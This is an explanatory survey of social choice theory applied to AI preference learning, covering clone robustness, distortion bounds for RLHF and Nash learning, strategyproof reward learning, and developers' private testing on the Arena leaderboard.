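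The comparison favours the linear program in other ways too. The program was designed to match the majority verdicts that the test counted, whereas Bradley-Terry was fitted to vote shares, which can favour a different statement. The Bradley-Terry fit also stopped after at most 100 steps, and its weights had to stay between −1 and 1, a limit like the one in the one-voter example. The step limit and the weight limit may both have raised Bradley-Terry's rates.

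These numbers have three further limits. The embeddings were frozen, but developers often train the whole network when they build a reward model. Five people can also agree by chance. If 80% of a population prefers one statement, five random members will all prefer it 33% of the time, so some of the unanimous pairs would be contested in a larger group. Finally, the rates measure how a reward ranks statements, not what a language model trained on that reward would write.

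### Near-copies of a response

The number of near-copies in the data can also change which response scores highest. In social choice, *clones* are alternatives that voters treat as nearly interchangeable, and a rule is *independent of clones* if adding a clone doesn't change the result. Clones are rare in elections but common among a language model's responses, which often express the same answer in slightly different words.

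Suppose 100 people compare three descriptions of Paris, one each about romance, art and food. Sixty prefer romance to art, 55 prefer romance to food, and 70 prefer art to food. Now suppose there is a second food description that is almost the same as the first, so people split evenly between the two.

| Description | Borda points, one food description | Borda points, two food descriptions |
|---|---|---|
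| Romance | 115 | 170 |
| Art | 110 | 180 |
| Food | 75 | 125 each |

Adding a second description of food moves art ahead of romance into first place, although nobody's preferences have changed. This happens because art does better against food than romance does, and the second description makes that comparison count twice. An idealized Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by Borda score, so the fitted reward changes in the same way.

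Majority labels would keep romance first here, because it beats every other description. But copies can change the Copeland rule's result when there is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie, and adding a copy of B gives A an extra win. Halpern and colleagues note a similar limit for *maximal lotteries*, which choose a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Exact copies don't affect these lotteries, but near-copies can, however close they are.

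Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the axiom to rewards. Let r be the reward fitted to the original responses and r′ the reward fitted after adding a response y′. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if for every tolerance δ > 0 there is a distance ε > 0 such that, whenever y′ is within ε of an existing response y,

$$|r'(y) - r'(y')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every original response } z$$

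The near-copy must therefore get almost the same score as the response it resembles, and no existing score may change much. The definition assumes that the data contain the true preference shares for all pairs. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit with the usual penalty on large scores does not satisfy this definition.

### Weighting responses by distinctness

Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Let S be the space of all possible responses, represented by their embeddings. The weight w(y) is the share of S that is closer to y than to any other response in the data. The fit then minimizes

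$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

For example, if S is the unit square and the responses are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response, at (0.9, 1), changes these weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The two similar responses together have a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone.

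The resulting reward orders responses by their weighted win rates. If romance, art and food each occupy a third of the space, the two food descriptions share one third. Romance then has a weighted win rate of 55% and art 53%, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. These figures are the same with one food description or two.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if every annotator's preferences change gradually across the space. There must be a constant K such that the values an annotator assigns to two responses never differ by more than K times the distance between them. Embeddings may meet this condition only if K is very large, and the guarantee would then apply only to extremely close copies. For example, adding the word "not" to a piece of medical advice may barely change its embedding but reverse everyone's opinion of it.

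Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on the choice of embedding, distance and space. Suppose one food description is about bakeries and the other about restaurants. An embedding that places them close together makes them split one share of the weight, and romance wins. If another embedding spreads all four descriptions evenly, each gets a quarter of the weight, the method becomes the standard fit, and art wins. The theorem holds in both cases. The developer who chooses the embedding is judging whether bakeries and restaurants count as one answer or two.

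Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris", using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to imitate three types of annotator. With the standard fit, the highest-scoring topic changed from romance to art after they added near-copies to the data. With the weighted fit, each topic's average score stayed roughly the same. They chose this case to show that the problem can occur, and draw no conclusion about how common it is in real preference data. Someone could also add near-copies on purpose, for instance a company that submits several variants of one model to a leaderboard.

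Anyone applying a theorem about a fixed list of responses should check whether its guarantee still holds for the reward model's function class and for the way the responses were sampled. To test the function class, they can fit the type of reward model that will be used and count how many unanimous preferences it reverses among held-out responses. To test the sampling, they can add paraphrases of some responses, refit the model, and see whether the order of the others changes.

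## What sparse and noisy comparisons can guarantee

The Pell Grant example showed that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which response is better for people on average, because the labels don't record how much anyone cares. People choose less consistently when they care less, so real choices carry some of that information, but not enough to recover the average.

### Equal votes, unequal welfare

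Suppose each person gets a utility u between 0 and 1 from every response, and chooses y over z with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y) - u(z))\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to each person separately. The number β is the *steepness* of the noise. The higher it is, the more reliably people choose the response that is better for them. With β = 4, someone who gains 1 from y chooses it 98.2% of the time, and someone who loses 0.263 chooses it 25.9% of the time.

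In one population, everyone is indifferent between y and z, so half choose y. In another, a third of people gain 1 from y and choose it with probability 98.2%, while two thirds lose 0.263 and choose it with probability 25.9%. The share choosing y is again 1/3 × 98.2% + 2/3 × 25.9% = 50%, but the average gain from y is 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.263 = 0.158. If each person votes once, we can't tell the two populations apart, however many people vote.

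This happens because the curve flattens as the gain grows. A gain of 0.263 raises the chance of choosing y by 24 percentage points, and raising the gain from 0.263 to 1 adds only another 24. Halpern and colleagues note that any curve that isn't a straight line has the same problem. If the chance of choosing y rose in a straight line from 0% for a loss of 1 to 100% for a gain of 1, y would get 58% of the second population's votes, and the average gain could be calculated exactly from that share.

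### How much welfare a method can lose

*Distortion* measures the damage in the worst case. For an alignment method f, it is

$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility that any policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the policy that } f \text{ returns}}$$

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means some population could get only half of what was possible. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006 for voters who report rankings without error, a setting in which the Borda rule's distortion is infinite.

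Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, showed that noisy choices make it finite. They proved three main results for unlimited data:

- If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about β/2 when β is large.
- Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in an average pairwise vote, attains this limit exactly.
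- RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the original model has a worst-case distortion of at least about β when β is large, and never more than the square of the formula above.

The first result extends the example. Suppose y is worth 1 to a third of people and nothing to the rest, and there are 100 other responses, each worth 0.263 to the rest and nothing to the first group. Every pair splits 50–50, so a method can find y only by luck and will almost always return one of the others. The average utility is then 0.175 instead of 0.333, a ratio of 1.9. If choosing y over another response instead gains about 2% of people 1 and loses the other 98% 0.01, the ratio is 2.07, which is the limit for β = 4.

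The same curve explains why Nash learning does no worse. At its steepest, the curve rises by β/4 per unit of utility, and over a full unit it rises by s = σ(β) − 1/2. Since it flattens as the gap grows, every person satisfies

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(x) - s\,u(y)$$

The Nash policy gets at least half the votes against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and over both policies' responses therefore gives 0 ≤ (β/4) × U(Nash) − s × U(best), where U is average utility. So the ratio U(best)/U(Nash) can't exceed (β/4)/s, which is the formula in the first result. The proof for the Borda rule, and so for RLHF, uses the inequality twice, which produces the square.

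| Steepness β | Chance of choosing a response that is better by 0.1 | Chance if it is better by 1 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 60% | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their mistakes are the only sign of how much they care. When β is very low, the guarantee is close to 1, but each choice is almost a coin toss, so a method needs many more comparisons to get near that guarantee.

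A developer can't determine β from pooled votes, because a 50–50 split is compatible with any value of β. The theorem also assumes that everyone shares one β and one utility scale from 0 to 1. This assumption is a value judgment as well as a statistical one, because it determines how one person's gain weighs against another's loss.

The bounds for RLHF change when training limits how far the model can drift from the original. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β because the compared responses are unlike the model's own outputs. Nash learning keeps its guarantee. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a more favourable result for RLHF from Oko and colleagues, a bound of order β. This bound requires that the comparisons be drawn from the original model and that developers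 cap the fitted rewards.

### Distortion on real preferences

A distortion of 2.07 describes a worst case: populations in which a tiny minority cares intensely, almost everyone else is slightly opposed, and every vote is tied. It doesn't predict that users will lose half their welfare. A method with a better worst case may still do worse than other methods on an actual population.

Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and evaluated the learned policies on held-out people's ratings. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, so β was infinite and the theory guaranteed nothing. They repeated the test with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing sixteen personas. Because a policy can be good on average but bad for a group, they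 reported distortion for the worst-off of several overlapping groups, including the whole population.

| Policy | Coffees, human ratings | Answers, synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method, which can treat groups differently | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With β = 4, Nash learning's figure for the coffees was 1.27. The distortion for the whole population can't have been higher, so it was far below the limit of 2.07. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for the population average, yet serving a random coffee was better than Nash learning for the worst-off group. The ratios might be larger in a less restricted test, because in this one neither the policies nor the benchmark could move far from a random choice.

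Another approach is to compute the largest loss, or distortion, that is compatible with the available rankings. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, do this with linear programs, assuming that people rank truthfully and that utilities are weighted sums of known features. They applied it to film ratings and to 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. The computed distortion fell on both datasets as the number of features rose, although the theoretical worst case gets worse. A developer could use this method to bound the loss for one dataset instead of for every conceivable one, though the bound would depend on the choice of features.

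Wojtowicz and colleagues studied *random dictatorship*, which settles each question the way one randomly chosen person would. Its distortion is unbounded, because a weak majority preference can override a very strong minority one. In their linear model, RLHF has the same average effect as this rule if labels contain no errors, training and deployment involve the same questions, and each person provides the same share of the labels on every question. They fitted utilities to individuals' choices in four datasets and computed how much welfare the rule loses relative to the best policy.

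| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who should get donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a runaway car should hit | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses are substantial but far from unbounded, and they are larger where people disagree more. We can't compare them directly with the coffee ratios, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the improvement over choosing at random. They also calculate welfare from fitted utilities, so errors in the fits affect the estimates. When they tested for one such error by adding squared features to the utilities, decisions based on the simpler utilities lost at most 4% of welfare.

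### What richer questions reveal

Asking each person the same question again can help us learn how much people care. With β = 4, this separates the indifferent population from the divided one, but a third population shows that repeating the question isn't enough.

| Population | Average gain from y | Choose y | Give the same answer twice | Choose y three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
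| Everyone is indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| A third gain 1, two thirds lose 0.263 | 0.158 | 50% | 73% | 33% |
| Half gain 0.416, half lose 0.416 | 0 | 50% | 73% | 30% |

It takes three answers per person, not two, to distinguish the last two populations, although y is better on average in only one of them. All of this assumes that people choose independently each time. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, and would then seem to have a strong preference.

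Asking each person about two different pairs is more informative if preferences have some structure. Halpern and colleagues review papers by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues that model utilities as weighted sums of known features. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to learn how the different kinds of preference are distributed in the population. A developer could then maximize average utility or pursue another goal, such as protecting the worst-off. One comparison per person can't support such goals even in these models.

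The extra answers help only if the method tracks who gave them. Even with two or more comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound still holds for any rule that rarely picks a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. The Borda rule and Nash learning both meet this condition. Standard RLHF pools all the comparisons, so asking each annotator more questions would not improve its worst case.

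Asking people for the best of three responses can also reveal the distribution of utilities almost completely, according to a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that Halpern and colleagues summarize. This result too needs structural conditions, including a model of how people choose among three options. The example of the red and blue buses shows that a standard model of that kind can predict choices wrongly when options are similar.

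Response times are easier to collect, since a website can record them without asking annotators anything more. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so in the divided population the third who gain 1 should answer quickly. But inferring strength of preference from speed works only if the link between them is known and stable. An annotator may also be slow because the responses are long or because something interrupted them.

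### Voting with predicted preferences

*Virtual democracy* automates decisions that come up too often for people to vote on each one. Developers fit a model of each participant's preferences to that person's practice choices. For each new decision, the system predicts how every participant would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the predictions. Peters and colleagues report that most such systems use the Borda rule, partly because it tolerates prediction errors.

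*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Borda rule can tolerate errors in predicted votes. The proof assumes that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the person's true ranking, with independent errors that follow the Mallows model, in which each reversed pair makes a ranking less likely by a factor φ. If two options' Borda scores on the true votes are far enough apart, the rule very probably ranks them the same way on the predicted votes. Rules that follow the majority's preference between each pair of options have no such guarantee.

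For example, suppose 52% of a large group rank three options x, y, z and the other 48% rank them y, z, x. With φ = 0.5, a prediction orders neighbouring options correctly 67% of the time, and the top and bottom options 76% of the time.

| | True votes | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer x to y | 52% | 46% |
| Borda points per voter for x | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Borda points per voter for y | 1.48 | 1.21 |
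| Borda points per voter for z | 0.48 | 0.78 |

The majority for x disappears because the people who prefer x rank it just above y, where errors are most common, while those who prefer y rank x well below it. A larger group would make this reversal more certain. The Borda scores all move towards the average of 1 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. With four options the shrinkage is slightly uneven, so options with nearly equal scores can swap places, which is why the theorem requires a gap.

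The theorem guarantees only that errors seldom change the Borda rule's answer. In this example, the rule picks y even from the true votes, although a majority prefers x. Someone who thinks the majority should win would consider that result wrong, even though it is stable.

The best-known application is WeBuildAI, a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that takes surplus food to charities. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of their own priorities, and the system counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. Peters and colleagues describe it as a pilot system that makes recommendations. The project's researchers, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, reported in 2019 that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that the algorithm distributed food more fairly.

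Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed the project's data, which contain 45 choices from each of 19 participants between recipients described by seven features, such as poverty, distance and time since the last donation. Linear models fitted to some of a person's choices correctly predicted that person's other choices 79.5% of the time. Some of the error may come from participants choosing inconsistently.

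An error rate of about one in five doesn't rule out a reliable Borda ranking, but the theorem also requires independent errors. If every model lacks a feature that matters, such as whether a shelter has a refrigerator, they will all err in the same direction. Adding participants would not correct this shared error, and it would not be visible in an accuracy figure.

### Statements written by a language model

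In *Generative Social Choice* (2024), Fish, Gölz and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. Their method summarizes many people's written opinions in a short list of statements, and every sufficiently large group with a shared view should find itself represented. A language model answers two kinds of query. One asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and the other asks for a new statement that suits many of the people in a group. With 100 people and five statements, the method works as follows:

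1. Ask for the statement that makes the 20th-highest rating among the remaining people as high as possible.
2. Assign the statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and remove them.
3. Repeat until there are five statements.

If the queries are exact, there cannot be 20 people who would all rate the same statement at least t but each rate their assigned statement below t. To see why, consider the first round in which the method assigns a statement to any of those 20. All of them were still present, so at least 20 people would have rated some statement at least t. The statement the method chose must do at least as well, so the member it removed rates that statement at least t.

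Language models don't answer such queries exactly, so Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved guarantees for approximate queries in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. The argument above shows why small errors weaken the guarantee only slightly. Suppose the new statement's 20th-highest rating falls short of the best possible by at most δ, and each predicted rating is wrong by at most ε. At least one of the 20 people then rates their assigned statement at t − δ − 2ε or higher. One ε accounts for a possible underestimate of the 20th-highest rating, and the other for a possible overestimate of that person's rating of their assigned statement.

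Fish and colleagues tested the method in a survey about abortion policy. Of 100 US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the five statements. This is encouraging but doesn't test the guarantee directly, because high ratings don't show whether some group of 20 would have preferred another statement. Researchers can measure ε by comparing predicted ratings with people's actual ones. They can't measure δ in the same way, because nobody knows the best possible statement. Finding a better one gives only a lower bound on δ.

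Anyone relying on such a guarantee should check whether it weakens gradually as the data get worse, and whether anyone has measured how bad the data are. If the error rate is known, they can add errors at that rate to the comparisons, refit, and see how often the winner changes. They should do this once with independent errors and once with errors that all annotators share, because only independent errors average out. More votes can't fix a problem like the 50–50 split between y and z, but asking a few hundred people to rate both responses would at least show whether one side cares much more than the other.

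## Guarantees when participants act strategically

Ratings show how much people care about a response only if people answer honestly. If a stronger rating carries more weight, someone with a mild preference has a reason to exaggerate it. Most axioms have a similar weakness, because they constrain how a rule treats reported preferences. If every voter prefers B to C but some report the opposite, a rule can rank C above B without violating Pareto optimality.

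### A profitable misreport

A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships when voters may submit any ranking, at least three alternatives can win, and the rule doesn't use chance. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter always gets their favourite of the alternatives that can win.

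The Borda rule is not a dictatorship, so some voter can gain by misreporting on some profile. Suppose voter 1 ranks four alternatives in the order A, B, C, D, and voters 2 and 3 rank them B, A, C, D.

| Reports | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | B |
| Voter 1 reports A, C, D, B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Voters 2 and 3 also report B, C, D, A | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | B and C tie |

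Under Borda count, voter 1 gets A elected by ranking A's strongest rival last. If the other two voters respond by ranking A last, C ties for first, even though everyone's true preferences place it third. An idealized Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by Borda score, so an annotator could manipulate a reward model in the same way.

Like Arrow's theorem, this one gives no failure rates. It doesn't establish how often a voter could gain by misreporting their preferences, or whether voters know enough about each other's preferences to find a misreport that works.

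### Strategic reports in schools and courses

Until 2005, Boston assigned children to public schools by a rule that rewarded families for ranking schools strategically. Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, and those admissions were final. It considered children who had ranked it second only if it had places left. A family that ranked a popular school first and missed out could therefore find its second choice already full.

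*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak, Roth and Sönmez, 2006) describes a parents' group that advised its members to rank a less popular school first, or at least to choose a safe second option. Not every family knew to do this. About 19% of students ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second, and about 27% of those students were left unassigned.

Boston switched to *deferred acceptance*. Children apply to their first choice, each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected children apply to their next choice. A school can later drop a child it kept if someone with higher priority applies. Ranking a popular school first therefore no longer harms a child's chances elsewhere, and the rule is strategyproof for families. City officials argued that this would protect parents who don't strategize, or don't do it well.

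Harvard Business School allocated courses by a draft, a version of the turn-taking rule that guarantees EF1. Students submitted rankings, and a computer picked one course at a time for each student, reversing the order of students after every round. A student whose favourite course is unpopular can gain by ranking a popular one above it, because the favourite will still be available in a later round. *The Multi-Unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2012) compared the rankings students submitted with the preferences they stated in surveys, and found that students did manipulate the draft in this way, causing significant welfare losses.

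The draft still produced higher welfare than its best-known strategyproof alternative, in which students take turns in random order but each picks a whole schedule at once. Early students then use their last picks on popular courses they barely want, while late students get none of those courses. A school that insisted on strategyproofness would have made its students worse off. (Course Match takes a middle way, with incentives to misreport that fade as the number of students grows.)

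### Misreports that gain nothing

People also misreport when honesty is their best strategy. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (Hassidim, Marciano, Romm and Shorrer, 2017) reviews the evidence, including a case from Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology, which uses deferred acceptance. Applicants could rank the same programme twice, with and without a scholarship. The scholarship had no conditions, yet roughly a fifth of the relevant applicants ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their list. This could only hurt them, although it made no difference to those who would not have won the scholarship anyway.

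Shorrer and Sóvágó found the same behaviour in Hungarian college admissions, where applicants gave up a free chance at a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars. Applicants made this mistake more often after a reform made funded places harder to get, and the mistake therefore less likely to cost them money.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation. To see that an honest ranking is best, a person usually has to compare outcomes case by case, holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where a person could depart from it, the worst outcome from sticking to it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. The person can then see that the strategy is best without comparing case by case.

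Suppose people pick prizes in a fixed order. On their turn, each person can take the best remaining prize, and no other choice could get them anything better, so honesty is obviously dominant. Now suppose they all submit rankings in advance and a computer picks for them in the same order. Depending on what the others submit, an honest ranking might get someone the worst prize, and a dishonest one might get them the second best. Honesty is still the best strategy, but seeing this takes more reasoning.

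Li had groups of four people divide four money prizes, either by submitting rankings or by taking turns. About 36% of the games with rankings ended differently from how they would have if everyone had played the best strategy, compared with about 7% of the games with turns. The rule, the incentives and the strategyproofness theorem were the same in both versions. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski later proved that deferred acceptance can't in general be made obviously strategyproof, so Boston couldn't have solved this problem by presenting its rule differently.

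A strategyproofness theorem describes people's incentives, but their behaviour depends on whether they perceive those incentives. In Boston, organized parents exploited a manipulable rule while others lost out. In Israel and Hungary, people misreported their preferences under a strategyproof rule, although they could not gain by doing so.

### Strategyproof reward learning

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the final model. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each annotator labels a fixed set of comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise. A dishonest annotator labels the comparisons as if they had different weights.

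In one of their examples, to which I have added concrete features, the developer picks the response with the highest total reward. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about politeness.

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Total if both are honest | Total if the first claims to dislike politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

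The first annotator claims to dislike politeness and so gets B, which they value at 0.75, instead of A, which they value at 0.5. The harm to others can be much larger than the gain. In another example, one annotator claims to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody. With suitable numbers, this annotator gains 0.01 while the others lose a total of about 1.

Preventing strategic misreporting entirely can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k annotators, the worst-case welfare under any strategyproof method is at most 1/k of the best possible. For example, suppose the method always follows one annotator, whose favourite response is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to everybody. With 100 annotators, the method achieves about 1% of the available welfare.

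They therefore add an assumption about what the model can do. Averaged over prompts, it must be able to set each feature to any level within a range, independently of the other features. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's labels by maximum likelihood (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate), and calculate a margin of error.
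2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

If the weights were known exactly, this would be fully strategyproof. The best policy sets a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive, and as low as possible if it is negative. If an annotator wants more detail and the median weight on detail is positive, the policy already provides as much as possible. If the median is negative despite their positive weight, reporting a larger weight leaves it negative. The trick in the table fails because the annotator can't get more detail by misreporting their weight on politeness.

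Since the method has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, the guarantee is only approximate. With high probability, an annotator's gain from misreporting is at most a constant times

$$\kappa \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and κ is larger when the comparisons are less informative about some policy the model could adopt. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound.

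The bound on lost welfare has two parts. With k annotators who each make n comparisons, the first part shrinks roughly as √(d/k), while the second grows in proportion to k√(d/n). If the number of annotators doubles, keeping the second part constant requires four times as many comparisons from each annotator, or eight times as many in total.

The first part relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which happens if preferences are spread symmetrically. It doesn't happen in the Pell Grant example, where the median value of mentioning the grant is −1 and the average is 3.2, regardless of the number of annotators. The median is robust to exaggeration because it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, but mentioning the grant is worthwhile here because some people value it strongly.

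### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules are strategyproof when people report linear preferences directly. They show that every such rule amounts to giving each participant their favourite item from a menu of possible model behaviours, where the menu depends only on the other participants' reports. Misreporting can't change a participant's menu, so it can't get them a better item. This describes all strategyproof rules but doesn't list them, because a single model has to be every participant's favourite from their own menu at once. An explicit list remains an open problem.

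In a simpler family of rules, the deployed model only ever chooses between two responses to a prompt, and people vote on every such pair. Gaining a vote must never lower a response's chance of being chosen, and a unanimous vote must decide the outcome. Every rule in this family is strategyproof, because a person's welfare is a sum over the pairs and an honest vote is best on each one. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because each vote has only two alternatives.

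Majority voting on each pair belongs to this family, and so does random dictatorship, in which the chance of choosing a response equals its share of the vote. Random dictatorship is strategyproof because a person's report matters only if the rule picks that person, who then gets what they asked for. Gibbard proved in 1977 that on an unrestricted domain with at least three alternatives, it is the only kind of strategyproof rule that uses chance and respects unanimity. Linear preferences over pairs are a smaller domain, so other rules also meet these conditions there. A developer can use one model that answers with suitable probabilities, which can give everyone the same expected welfare as drawing a person for each question.

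RLHF approximates this rule when labels contain no errors, under the conditions described in the previous section. When labels are noisy, people can benefit from exaggerating their preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who values one response 0.5 more than another would choose it 62% of the time. By choosing it every time, they make the trained model more likely to produce it. This is barely dishonest, since they do prefer that response. But if everyone labels this way, the labels no longer show how strongly anyone prefers a response.

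Both approaches avoid the impossibility theorem by dividing the outcome into parts and settling each part separately. Median of MLEs divides it into features, and the voting rules divide it into pairs. Anyone applying either result should check that the real system divides in the same way, since a model that must pick one response from many may not.

### Who would misreport

These theorems assume that annotators care how the final model behaves. Paid annotators may care more about finishing quickly. Their careless labels can do as much damage as strategic ones, but a rule that makes honesty optimal for people who want to influence the model gives these annotators no reason to take more care. Other researchers have designed payments that reward truthful feedback, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

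Users who give feedback have more reason to influence the model, for example to make it favour their politics or their employer's products. They can also act together, while strategyproofness as defined here concerns only one person acting alone. Two people can sometimes both gain by trading votes, with each voting the other's way on questions that matter little to them and a lot to the other.

Developers have the most to gain from manipulation, and they can do it without submitting false labels. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that misreporting is only one form of manipulation. Whoever designs the system also decides whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. In RLHF, the developer hires the annotators, writes their instructions and decides what to do with split votes. A strategyproofness theorem takes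 these decisions as given.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of developers acting strategically comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes. The ranking matters commercially to both the developers and the site's operator. The operator's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

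*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to show that this practice can help even when the versions are equally good. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference was within the expected noise, since both scores had margins of error of about 20 points. That is correct, but a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with margins like these, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

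The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

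Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the model was built to please the voters. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference between them. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best model, but that depends on whether voters reward what other users need. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

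Developers can also train on the prompts they receive through the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that this benchmark uses a language model to judge answers to 500 fixed questions, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

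The table compares the researchers' five recommendations with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private versions | Developers receive private results and may withdraw unreleased models, but can't stop a test of a public model |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several versions, subject to the system's capacity |
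| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena has also introduced its own rules. If a developer tested a model before release, the model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. When a score appears before the public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still listed extra exposure for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment, but the current version omits this example. These changes address lucky scores and substituted models, but a developer can still test many versions and release the one that voters like best.

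Insincere voting is a separate risk. Anyone can vote, so the operator has to detect organized groups from their behaviour. A proof that Bradley-Terry scores recover the voters' preferences would not prevent insincere voting. It would not solve the problem of private testing either, because that problem can arise even when every vote is sincere.

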